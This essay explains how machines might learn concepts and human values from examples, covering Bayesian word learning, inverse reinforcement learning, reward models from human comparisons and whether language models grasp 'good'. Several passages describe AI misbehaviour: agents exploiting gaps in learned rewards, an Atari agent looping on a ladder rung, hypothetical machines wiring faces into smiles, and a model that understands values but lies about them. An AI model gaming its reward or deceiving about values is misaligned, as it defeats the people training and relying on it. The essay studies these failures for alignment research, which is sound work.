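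People usually narrow a word's meaning when its examples are more alike than a broader meaning would lead them to expect. The size principle explains this well, but it doesn't fully describe how they learn, because they also use what they remember, what they know about words, and what they think the experimenter is doing.

### Who chose the examples?

A coincidence is suspicious only if the examples could easily have been different. A child whose family keeps three Labradors might hear "dog" only at home. If she treats these dogs as a random sample of everything the word covers, she will conclude that "dog" probably means "Labrador". But she has no reason to narrow the meaning if she realises that she is hearing about Labradors because they are the dogs in the house.

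The same is true when learners choose the examples. Suppose a pupil sees one fep, a Dalmatian, then fetches two more Dalmatians and asks whether they are feps too, and the teacher says yes. All three examples are Dalmatians only because the pupil looked for more Dalmatians. In the version of the model for such cases, the likelihood stays at 1/size(*h*) however many examples there are, so in our world of nine animals the probabilities would stay at 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in another study from 2007, which Spencer and colleagues discuss. People who had picked the further examples themselves applied the word more broadly than people whose teacher had picked them.

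A learner can infer more from a helpful teacher's examples than from random ones. To teach "dog", she will show a Dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier rather than three Dalmatians, because she knows that three Dalmatians would make the pupil think the word means "Dalmatian". If the three different dogs had been drawn at random, there would still be a probability of 0.23 that the word means "animal". But a teacher who meant "animal" would have included a cat. If the pupil knows that she always picks the clearest examples, he can be sure from the absence of a cat that she means "dog".

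Children are good at working out what a speaker intends. In a study by Michael Tomasello and Michelle Barton, an adult said "Let's glip the doll", did one thing to it and said "Oops!", then did another and said "There!" The children understood that "glip" meant the second action. By 18 months, children who hear a new word while looking at one object will check what the speaker is looking at and attach the word to that instead.

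Learners who draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out can be misled if the teacher left it out for no particular reason. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) studied preschool children after an adult had taught them one thing a toy could do. The children assumed that the toy did nothing else, since a teacher would have shown them. They spent less time on irrelevant actions than children who had not had a lesson, but they were also less likely to discover the toy's other functions.

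Anyone who chooses examples to train a machine has to consider how it will treat the selection. A developer illustrating harm may pick punches, burns and poisonings because nobody will dispute them. But if the learner follows the size principle and treats them as a random sample of harms, each further example of this kind will push it towards the narrower meaning "damage to a body". The developer would do better to include a theft or a betrayal early on, just as a good teacher includes a poodle when teaching the word "dog".

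### The number game

Researchers often compare people with language models using a game that Tenenbaum devised in the 1990s. A hidden computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a concept. The player sees up to four of them and judges which other numbers the program could produce. If the examples are 60, 80, 10 and 30, most people think of multiples of 10. All four numbers are also even, but there are 50 even numbers and only 10 multiples of 10, so the size principle favours the narrower rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. If the examples are 60, 52, 57 and 55, people think of a range of numbers around the fifties.

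Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the game to o1-mini, a model OpenAI released in 2024. They used 255 sets of examples for which other researchers had already collected people's answers. For each set, they asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 and averaged its answers over ten runs. They then compared both people's and o1-mini's answers with those of a Bayesian model. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average divergence from the Bayesian model was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini.

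The difference was greatest with only one example. Given just the number 10, people tended to accept numbers close to it and, to a lesser extent, numbers related to it by a rule, such as multiples of 5. o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had been given. With four examples, it came about as close to the Bayesian model as people did.

Bazigaran and Sohn looked for the cause by removing parts of the Bayesian model. The version that best fitted o1-mini's answers had no prior and chose whichever concept gave the examples the highest likelihood. The same version was the worst fit for people's answers. This fits o1-mini's failure with one example, because the likelihood is highest for the smallest concept that contains the example, and for 10 that is the number 10 alone. o1-mini behaved like the learner in our world of nine animals who treats every set as equally plausible and so never applies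 a word to anything new. It may have had suitable concepts, since it found rules well enough with more examples, but it did not use them to generalize from a single number.

People do not follow the Bayesian model closely either, so a language model's distance from it is not quite its distance from people. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026, *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*) compared the Bayesian model's predictions with people's answers on 51 of the sets and found a correlation of 0.66. For instance, when the examples are 66 and 78, the Bayesian model favours multiples of 6, which most people hardly consider.

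Lake and colleagues then trained a small neural network to imitate the Bayesian model, and trained it further on people's answers to other sets. Its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a network trained only on people's answers. A machine can therefore learn to generalise much as people do, at least in this game, but starting with roughly the right prior helped.

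o1-mini is an old model by now, and so are GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, which did worse than o1-mini in the same study. The broadest test of newer ones comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, who ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments covered everyday reasoning of many kinds, including concept learning. In those that used only text, the best model's average answers accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers. One half of the human participants could account for 93 per cent of the variation in the other half. Larger and newer models matched people better, but they improved much more slowly on this than on tests of mathematics and programming.

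Learners with different expectations can learn different concepts from the same examples. Suppose a teacher in the number game has the range from 15 to 39 in mind and gives 15, 39 and 35 as examples. All three numbers are also odd. With equal priors, the size principle favours the range by eight to one, because the range contains 25 numbers and the game has 50 odd numbers. But a learner with a strong enough preference for rules would still choose "odd numbers" and wrongly accept 41. Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini relied on rules more than people did, so a model might well learn a concept that fits every example but is not the one its teacher meant.

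## Can a machine infer what people value from what they choose?

The teacher in the number game gives examples to convey a concept, but people's choices are evidence of what they value even when they aren't teaching anyone, as when a woman walks the long way home to avoid a steep hill. Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, judgements or words, so that a machine can act on it. If it worked well enough, nobody would have to define "harm", because a machine could learn what people want to avoid by observing their choices.

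Researchers usually represent values with a reward function, which gives states or actions numerical scores that represent what an agent is trying to achieve. A reward function for chess is easy to write, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg. In reinforcement learning, a program looks for behaviour that scores highly on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour.

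The method can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use, by Google Maps. Engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A program that has learned these preferences can plan a route in a town where it has seen no drivers, whereas one that had only copied drivers' turns would be little use there.

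### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a machine watches a man walk to work every morning. A reward function that gives every state the same score fits his behaviour, because it makes walking to work as good as any other choice. Ng and Russell excluded this function by requiring the observed behaviour to score higher than the alternatives, but many other reward functions meet that requirement.

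Some of them come from a simple recipe. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Then, whenever the agent moves from a state *s* to a state *s′*, add this to the reward:

*γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose a woman walks from home through a park to a bakery, reaching the bakery is worth 10 to her, and γ is 0.9. She reaches the bakery on her second step, so the reward is delayed by one step and the walk is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now give the park a potential of 5 and everywhere else a potential of 0. Entering the park earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and going from the park to the bakery earns 10 − 5 = 5. The total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is 9 again.

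The new function seems to describe someone who likes parks, but the best walk under it is the same. The agent loses what it gained from entering a state when it leaves, so over a whole journey the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point. The agent's actions don't affect that amount, so the best behaviour does not change.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a machine could learn from unlimited data of various kinds:

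| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best |
| How often a person takes each action, if better actions are more likely by a known formula | Added potentials, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons between whole courses of events | Added potentials that are equal at every starting point, and rewards for events that nobody can reach |
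| Noisy comparisons between any stretches of events | Only rewards for events that cannot happen |

Comparisons that contain mistakes can reveal more about what someone values than perfect ones. If someone chooses A over B 95 times in 100 but C over D only 55 times, we can infer that the difference between A and B matters more to her. If she never made a mistake, we could infer only the order of her preferences. But this works only if people's mistakes exactly follow the formula we assume relates them to strength of preference, and Skalse and colleagues note that real people are unlikely to fit such a formula.

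Different reward functions can explain the same choices. This ambiguity often does no harm if the machine acts in the environment where it learned, but it can matter a great deal if the environment changes. Suppose a man takes a ferry that gets him to work nine days in ten and leaves him stranded on the tenth. If reaching work is worth 10 and being stranded is worth 0, taking the ferry is worth 9 on average. It is also worth 9 if reaching work is worth 0 and being stranded is worth 90. The two functions predict the same behaviour as long as the odds stay the same. If storms begin to stop the ferry every second day, a machine with the second function will assign the ferry a value of 45, five times what it was before.

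Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function can fit everything in the first environment and still assign arbitrary values to actions whose chances of success have changed.

Watching people in more than one environment helps reveal what they value. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. A few weeks of storms would show whether the man likes being stranded. But we also have to assume something about what he believes. If he has not heard about the storms, he may keep going to the ferry even though he hates being stranded. Economists often assume that people's expectations match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

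### When people make mistakes

People's errors make it much harder to infer what they value from what they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens could beat, and Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet rather than folding. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

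Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function *R* together with a planner *p*, which stands for everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases. Her behaviour is *p(R)*. The same behaviour fits a rational agent that wants *R*, and also an anti-rational agent that wants −*R* and always chooses whatever serves its goal worst. It also fits an agent with no goals, whose planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward is. For any reward function, some planner will produce the same behaviour.

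More observation does not solve this, because the argument holds even if the machine knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Watching the commuter through a storm could help only because we assumed he was trying to get what he wanted.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any program that describes the true pair can be turned into a program for the behaviour by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn that into a description of the agent with no goals, so this agent is never much more complicated than the true explanation. The anti-rational agent is about as simple as the rational one, since adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

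Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of their behaviour has to include this pattern, and a description of what they want must also specify how much of each offer was a mistake. All of Armstrong and Mindermann's comparisons of length assume a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. Simplicity depends on the choice of language, as it did for "green" and "grue".

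People infer what others want all the time, so the result implies that they use something besides a record of behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions. A machine would still need them if it asked people what they want. In the formal argument, saying "I wanted to win" is one more piece of behaviour, and an anti-rational agent might say it because it wanted to lose. A machine can learn from people's words once it assumes that they usually mean what they say, but it can't get that assumption from the words alone.

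### Assumptions that might be enough

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. We don't conclude that she likes losing sleep and missing deadlines, because we know that people underestimate how long things take. A machine that attributed her behaviour to the wrong bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasures, might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

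Because nobody can list every human bias, Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how people plan. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out the anti-rational agent, so they added one of two further assumptions. The first is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. If we took this too far, we would treat every mistake as intended and conclude that the student wanted to miss her deadline. The second is that we already know what people want in some tasks, so we can learn their biases there and correct for them elsewhere.

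Sport and games are natural places to look for such tasks. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants to win, so they could infer what the players believed about where to serve.

Shah and colleagues tested their methods on simulated people moving around a grid. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network they used as a planner was so imprecise that using it reduced accuracy overall. Knowing the right bias can help, though. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) imagine a person near a dangerous hole with a prize on either side. A rational person would move away whatever the prizes were worth, and so reveal nothing about them. An optimist would take the risk and go for the larger prize, and so reveal which one was worth more.

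A machine could also look for bias by changing what people experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among the same options and increasingly picks those that seem to go well. Suppose she remembers half of her bad meals as good ones. A restaurant that is good 40 per cent of the time will then seem good 70 per cent of the time (40 plus half of the other 60). She will choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the restaurant really were good 70 per cent of the time, so a machine that only watches her choices cannot tell whether she is biased or the restaurant is that good.

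A user with confirmation bias discounts bad results more as she becomes more confident. Biechy and colleagues proved that a machine could detect this bias by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user would give up on the option, while a biased user who was already confident enough would keep choosing it. The test can fail for someone whose bias does not depend on what she believes, and the proof assumes a particular rule for how people choose. Most people would also object to an assistant that deliberately gave them bad results, such as bad meals, to study their reaction.

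These assumptions can be useful without being exactly true. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far people's behaviour can differ from each of the usual models before a machine draws the wrong conclusions. To use such a result, we still need to know roughly how people make mistakes, which we have to learn from psychology or from people's judgements of one another.

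### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models rarely infer rewards from what people do in daily life. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The usual model of these choices is:

*P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))*

If the two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that they will choose A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. Developers train a network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, and adjust it until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. They then use its scores in reinforcement learning.

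People compare answers to the same request, so only the differences between those answers' scores affect the fit. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one request doesn't change the fit. A score of 7 for a poem and 5 for a tax calculation therefore doesn't mean that people prefer the poem. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measure.

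The comparisons also don't determine how to score answers unlike those people compared. If the more accurate answer was also the longer one in every pair, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length fit the comparisons equally well, but they would score a long, wrong answer differently. Length may even fit better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people may choose a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is mistaken. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that if all the rejected answers were obviously bad, the model may learn about format or when to refuse, but little about subtle questions of truth.

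Reinforcement learning makes such gaps more serious because it searches for high-scoring answers, including kinds that nobody has compared. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that a reward model can predict familiar comparisons accurately and still be a poor guide for training. Combining several reward models helps, but they can all have the same gaps.

Developers can allow for human error by multiplying the difference in scores by a factor β, which is high when they trust a judgement and low when they don't. Earlier methods set β for a whole type of task or for each person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues against lowering β for every judgement in a situation that invites bias, because this also discounts the judgements of people who avoided it. Setting β for each judgement would be better, but someone has to decide which judgements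 are biased, which again requires a normative assumption.

### Seeing the situation as the person sees it

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a machine cannot reliably infer people's values unless it also works out which concepts they are using to understand their situation. In the paper's example, a man standing in a bicycle lane may not have noticed that it is one, and an observer who assumes he knows could conclude that he wants to be hit. The paper calls a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal.

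Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan with a correct picture, *T*, of what each action will lead to. Rane and colleagues replace it with the person's own picture, *T̃*, and infer this together with the reward *R* from the observed path ζ:

*P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)*

They also give a limit on how much worse a machine can do by ignoring the person's construal. The limit is the product of the largest reward, the greatest difference between *T* and *T̃* for any action, and γ/(1 − γ)². The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the limit grows quickly as distant rewards matter more, though the actual loss may be far smaller.

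In Rane and colleagues' main example, a woman prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she goes to the restaurant because she doesn't realise that the building she must pass through to reach the bakery's courtyard is unlocked. They turned this into simple mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal, where light blue notches in the dark blue blocks served as shortcuts. One simulated walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, so it could reach pink in only one of three mazes. When a program inferred only rewards, it assigned a high probability to this walker preferring yellow. Inferring the walker's construal of the maze as well gave the correct answer, pink.

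Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred. For this walker, 70 per cent answered correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent for the three easier ones. Across the four walkers, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that inferred construals and at 0.76 with those of the other program, although four cases are very few for a correlation. The instructions told people that walkers might not pay attention to the notches, and that each walker always chose the preferred goal if it seemed reachable. The experiment therefore shows that people can use these assumptions, but not where they get them in ordinary life.

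The woman in the example does not lack a concept either, since she knows what an unlocked door is and is only mistaken about this one. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives a better example of a missing concept. A young child watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and thinks the tall glass has more. If the child chooses the tall glass, a machine might infer that the child likes tall glasses. To infer instead that the child wants more juice, it has to take into account that the child judges quantity by height.

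A machine may be able to learn something about people's values without learning their concepts first. The simpler program did well when walkers used the notches, and the better program inferred construals and rewards at the same time. But the mazes allowed only two construals, which the researchers had written into the program. For a word like "fair", nobody could list all the ways people might see a situation.

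### Means and ends

A machine can still infer the wrong values when it understands the situation and people make no mistakes. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case, but might look for a healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing a means, such as eating vegetables to be healthy, with an end can be disastrous.

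They distinguish the reward of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also counts the rewards it is likely to lead to. A dentist's waiting room has a low reward but can have a high value. They say that a learned reward function *r̂* conflates the two if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a mixture of the true reward *r* and the value *V* under the best behaviour:

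*r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

This β measures how much value has got into the mixture, and has nothing to do with trust in people's judgements.

The example has three states. An agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay, or move on to the goal, which has a large reward *M* and sends it back to the start. If *M* = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle lasts about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do.

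The intermediate state has a high value because the goal comes next. If we set the value of the common state at 0, the values of the other two are about 18.6 and 19.8. With β = 0.1, the learned rewards for the three states are therefore about 0, 0.96 and 19.98. Under these rewards, the full cycle earns only 0.21 per step, whereas staying in the intermediate state earns 0.96. An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay there permanently and receive a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any β above about 0.06 causes this failure. Marklund and colleagues proved that any degree of conflation, however small, can cause it if *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

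Learning from comparisons can produce this confusion. People comparing two single steps from the same state will naturally prefer the one with better prospects, but the usual method assumes they are judging only the immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues proved that the method then learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons that link all the states, and people whose choices follow the formula with σ and reflect the true values. If people compare longer stretches, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

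The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict to fit real cases exactly. But they expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues used learned rewards to train agents on video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist washing for a minute and then build up to longer periods. An AI that had learned to value that first minute for its own sake might keep asking for one minute and never cure the patient.

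Rewarding a step towards a goal does not have to cause this. The potential of 5 for the park also rewarded the woman for getting closer to the bakery, but she lost the 5 when she left, and each extra step in the park would have given her a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. With a conflated reward, the agent is rewarded again for every step it stays.

Seeing what people do when a means stops working helps distinguish means from ends. If someone learns that vegetables do nothing for her health and keeps choosing them, she probably likes them. A record of her dinners from before she found out would not show whether she chose vegetables for her health or because she liked them.

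## Do language models already understand what people mean by "good"?

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed teaching machines what people value by training them on faces, voices and body language. A woman's face may show whether she likes vegetables even if a record of her dinners doesn't. Hibbard, a computer scientist, thought that written laws for machines would fail as expert systems had, because applying a law takes judgement. He wanted to give machines a kind of emotion instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people. Engineers would then build this learned recognition permanently into more intelligent machines, so that people's happiness reinforced whatever the machine had done and their unhappiness discouraged it.

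Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might kill unhappy people, so he suggested modelling its concern on a mother's love for each of her children. But he took it for granted that a machine could learn from examples what happiness looks like.

### Smiles the size of a molecule

Yudkowsky objected that a machine like this might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone who could build a superintelligent machine could also make it recognise expressions better than people do, so smiley faces would not fool it. When the two argued by email, Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness.

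Yudkowsky (2006) answered that he meant friendliness, and that Hibbard had confused telling two things apart with classifying them. Any program can tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling person because the images contain different pixels, but the pixels don't determine whether both count as smiles. He illustrated this with an old story, which he could not trace to a source, about army researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The network failed the Pentagon's tests because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Yudkowsky added that someone who wanted to sort photographs by weather could have used the same pictures and labels, and been dismayed when the network learned to detect tanks.

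His 2008 essay sets out the problem with two small datasets. In the first, a person has labelled eleven pictures as smiles (+) or not (−). The second contains eleven new cases that the machine encounters after becoming superintelligent, including nanofactories, which build things molecule by molecule.

| Kind of thing | Labelled examples | New cases | Classification we want | Rival classification |
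|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | 3 (+) | 1 | + | + |
| Frowns | 4 (−) | 2 | − | − |
| Cats | 2 (−) | 2 | − | − |
| A boat and a car | 2 (−) | 0 | − | − |
| Galaxies | 0 | 2 | − | − |
| Nanofactories | 0 | 2 | − | − |
| Molecular smiley faces | 0 | 2 | − | + |

Both classifications fit every labelled example, and they differ on only two of the new cases. The machine's inductive bias determines which one it adopts, but the correct choice depends on our purpose. Someone sorting paintings would count the Mona Lisa as smiling, though she is only paint. We exclude the molecular faces because we know what the machine will do with its answer, and we don't want a galaxy full of them. The person who labelled the eleven pictures never had to think about this, so the labels carry no information about it.

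By 2004 Hibbard had changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is from people's expressions of agreement. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem from recognizing happiness to recognizing agreement, because the machine might count tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. He also pointed out in the 2008 essay that a machine that aimed at smiles could do harm even with a perfect concept of a human smile. It could get smiles by pleasing people while it was weak, and later by wiring their faces into permanent smiles. Learning the right concept and aiming at the right thing are therefore separate problems, and much of the later argument has been about which one he thought was hard.

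### The case that the worry has failed

The AI researcher Alex Turner has since asked a language model whether making molecular smiley faces would be good, and got the answer no. Turner thinks that Yudkowsky relied too much on counting the concepts that fit the examples. Yudkowsky had said that learning is mostly inductive bias, so Turner's complaint is really that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about the biases machines would have. Yudkowsky also mocked the idea of teaching a program chess by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Neural networks now play chess well after roughly this kind of training.

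An argument from 2012 explains how a machine could come to have suitable biases. Let *K(y)* be the length of the shortest computer program that produces some data *y*, such as a library of books and photographs. The extra length needed to describe a concept *x*, once we have described the data, is:

*K(x | y) = K(x + y) − K(y)*

A program written from scratch to specify "the expression of a happy person" has to be very long, because it must define what a person is and what happiness is. A program for "anything with the outline of a smile" is much shorter. But a learner that has to describe millions of books and photographs concisely will need the concepts of a person and of happiness anyway. It can then reuse them to specify "the expression of a happy person" with little extra code. Language models are in a fairly similar situation during pretraining.

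Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, drew a broader conclusion from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He was criticizing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Its researchers had often described how hard it is to specify a function that could tell a machine how good any outcome is. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described how Mickey Mouse, in the film *Fantasia*, orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a machine that grants wishes literally. If you wish for your mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, the machine may throw her out of the building.

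Barnett argued that GPT-4 does not make mistakes like these, that it usually does what people mean, and that it gives reasonable answers when asked whether an outcome is good. He distinguished this from merely understanding human values, since a machine that understood them might lie about them or say nothing. Because people can ask GPT-4 questions and use its answers, he thought it was close to supplying the function that MIRI wanted, at about the level of an ordinary person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes.

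Three claims need separate evidence: that a model can apply the concept of good correctly, that it represents the concept internally much as people do, and that it acts on the concept. A model could apply the concept correctly without acting on it, just as a con artist can apply the concept of honesty very well and still deceive people.

### Applying the concept

Turner's question is weak evidence by itself. People have been discussing molecular smiley faces online since at least 2006, so the right answer may have been in a model's training data. The range of ordinary cases that models handle is better evidence. They can explain why it is worse for someone to be rescued badly burned than unhurt, or why a surgeon's incision is different from a stabbing, and nobody wrote rules for these cases.

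But a model can explain a concept correctly and still fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, where guessing would get half of them wrong, and failed 40 per cent of the time both when asked to produce an example and when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

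Mancoridis and colleagues explain why exams work for people and may not work for models. Let *F* be the set of ways in which people might interpret a concept, and *f\** the correct one. Examiners look for a small set of questions, *S*, with this property:

*If f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.*

People misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get all their haikus wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. A model may misunderstand the concept in a way that is not in *F*, and it can then answer every question in *S* correctly but still go wrong elsewhere. This is underdetermination again. An examiner can test a person with a few questions only because people's inductive biases have already ruled out most other interpretations.

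A model might have a consistent concept that differs from ours, or no consistent concept at all. To find out which, the researchers had models produce examples and later asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, whether the examples were correct. They scored inconsistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model agreed with itself no more often than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. Two models that reason at length before answering were far more consistent, with scores of 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks.

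Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who could define these concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than people's scores on the same tasks. Some of the tasks, such as spotting psychological biases in strangers' posts online, were probably hard for people too. People, like Ryle's chess pupil, can also state what they cannot apply. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can infer little about today's best models from their error rates. Still, a good definition of harm from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a person, so a tester should give the model many varied cases to judge.

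How well a model has to apply "good" also depends on what we mean by human values. If they are whatever people say when we ask them, GPT-4 could already report them fairly well in 2023. Yudkowsky has often meant something more demanding, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Nobody can label examples of that with confidence, so we have no direct way to test a model on it. Barnett replies that Yudkowsky's early essays asked only for the judgements a person would actually make, such as that it is wrong to throw someone's mother out of a building, and that a higher standard is unreasonable.

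### Representing the concept

A model could give the right answers without organising its concepts as we do. To see how it organises them, researchers look at the lists of numbers inside the network that represent what it is processing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did this with a reverse dictionary in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025). They gave a model a few descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then asked it to supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The models had only been pretrained, with no further training on demonstrations or scores.

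LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, named the right object 80 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 89 per cent after 24. It was not simply copying from the prompt. When the researchers included the description being tested in the prompt, paired with a random word, the model at first repeated that word. Once they added enough correct pairs for other objects, it gave the right word.

They then compared the model's internal lists for every pair of objects to see which objects it treated as similar, and checked the results against people's judgements:

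| Test | LLaMA3-70B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings of how similar two words' meanings are | 0.78 | 0.46 for an older method based on single words |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects, as people did | 52% | 33% by guessing; about 68% is the most that people's own agreement allows |
| Sorting objects into categories such as animals and food | 91% | 78% for the older method |
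| Median correlation with people's ratings of features, such as how fast an animal is | 0.82 | 0.95 between two halves of the people |

The model, which was trained only on text, understandably did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Even so, text alone evidently conveys much of the structure of human concepts.

Among 67 models, those that did well at the reverse dictionary also resembled one another in which objects they represented as similar, while the weak ones each differed in their own way. The more closely a model's pattern of similarities matched LLaMA3-70B's, the better it tended to do on other tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83.

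Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with human data from classic 1970s studies of categories, including Rosch's typicality ratings. They grouped 1,049 items using the models' internal lists of numbers. The groups matched human categories well above chance, with scores of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But the lists hardly reflected typicality. If a model treats a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, its list for "robin" should be closer to its list for "bird" than its list for "penguin" is. For most of the models that generate text, this closeness correlated below 0.15 with people's ratings.

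The two results conflict less than they seem to. The correlations below 0.15 come from the lists a model starts with for single words, before it has processed any context. Xu and colleagues gave the model a full description and several examples, and it then ranked animals by speed or size much as people do. A model may therefore have the information without storing it in its list for "robin". But a lack of context can't be the whole explanation, because when Shani and colleagues put the words into short prompts, the correlations with typicality were generally even weaker in the layers that best separated the categories.

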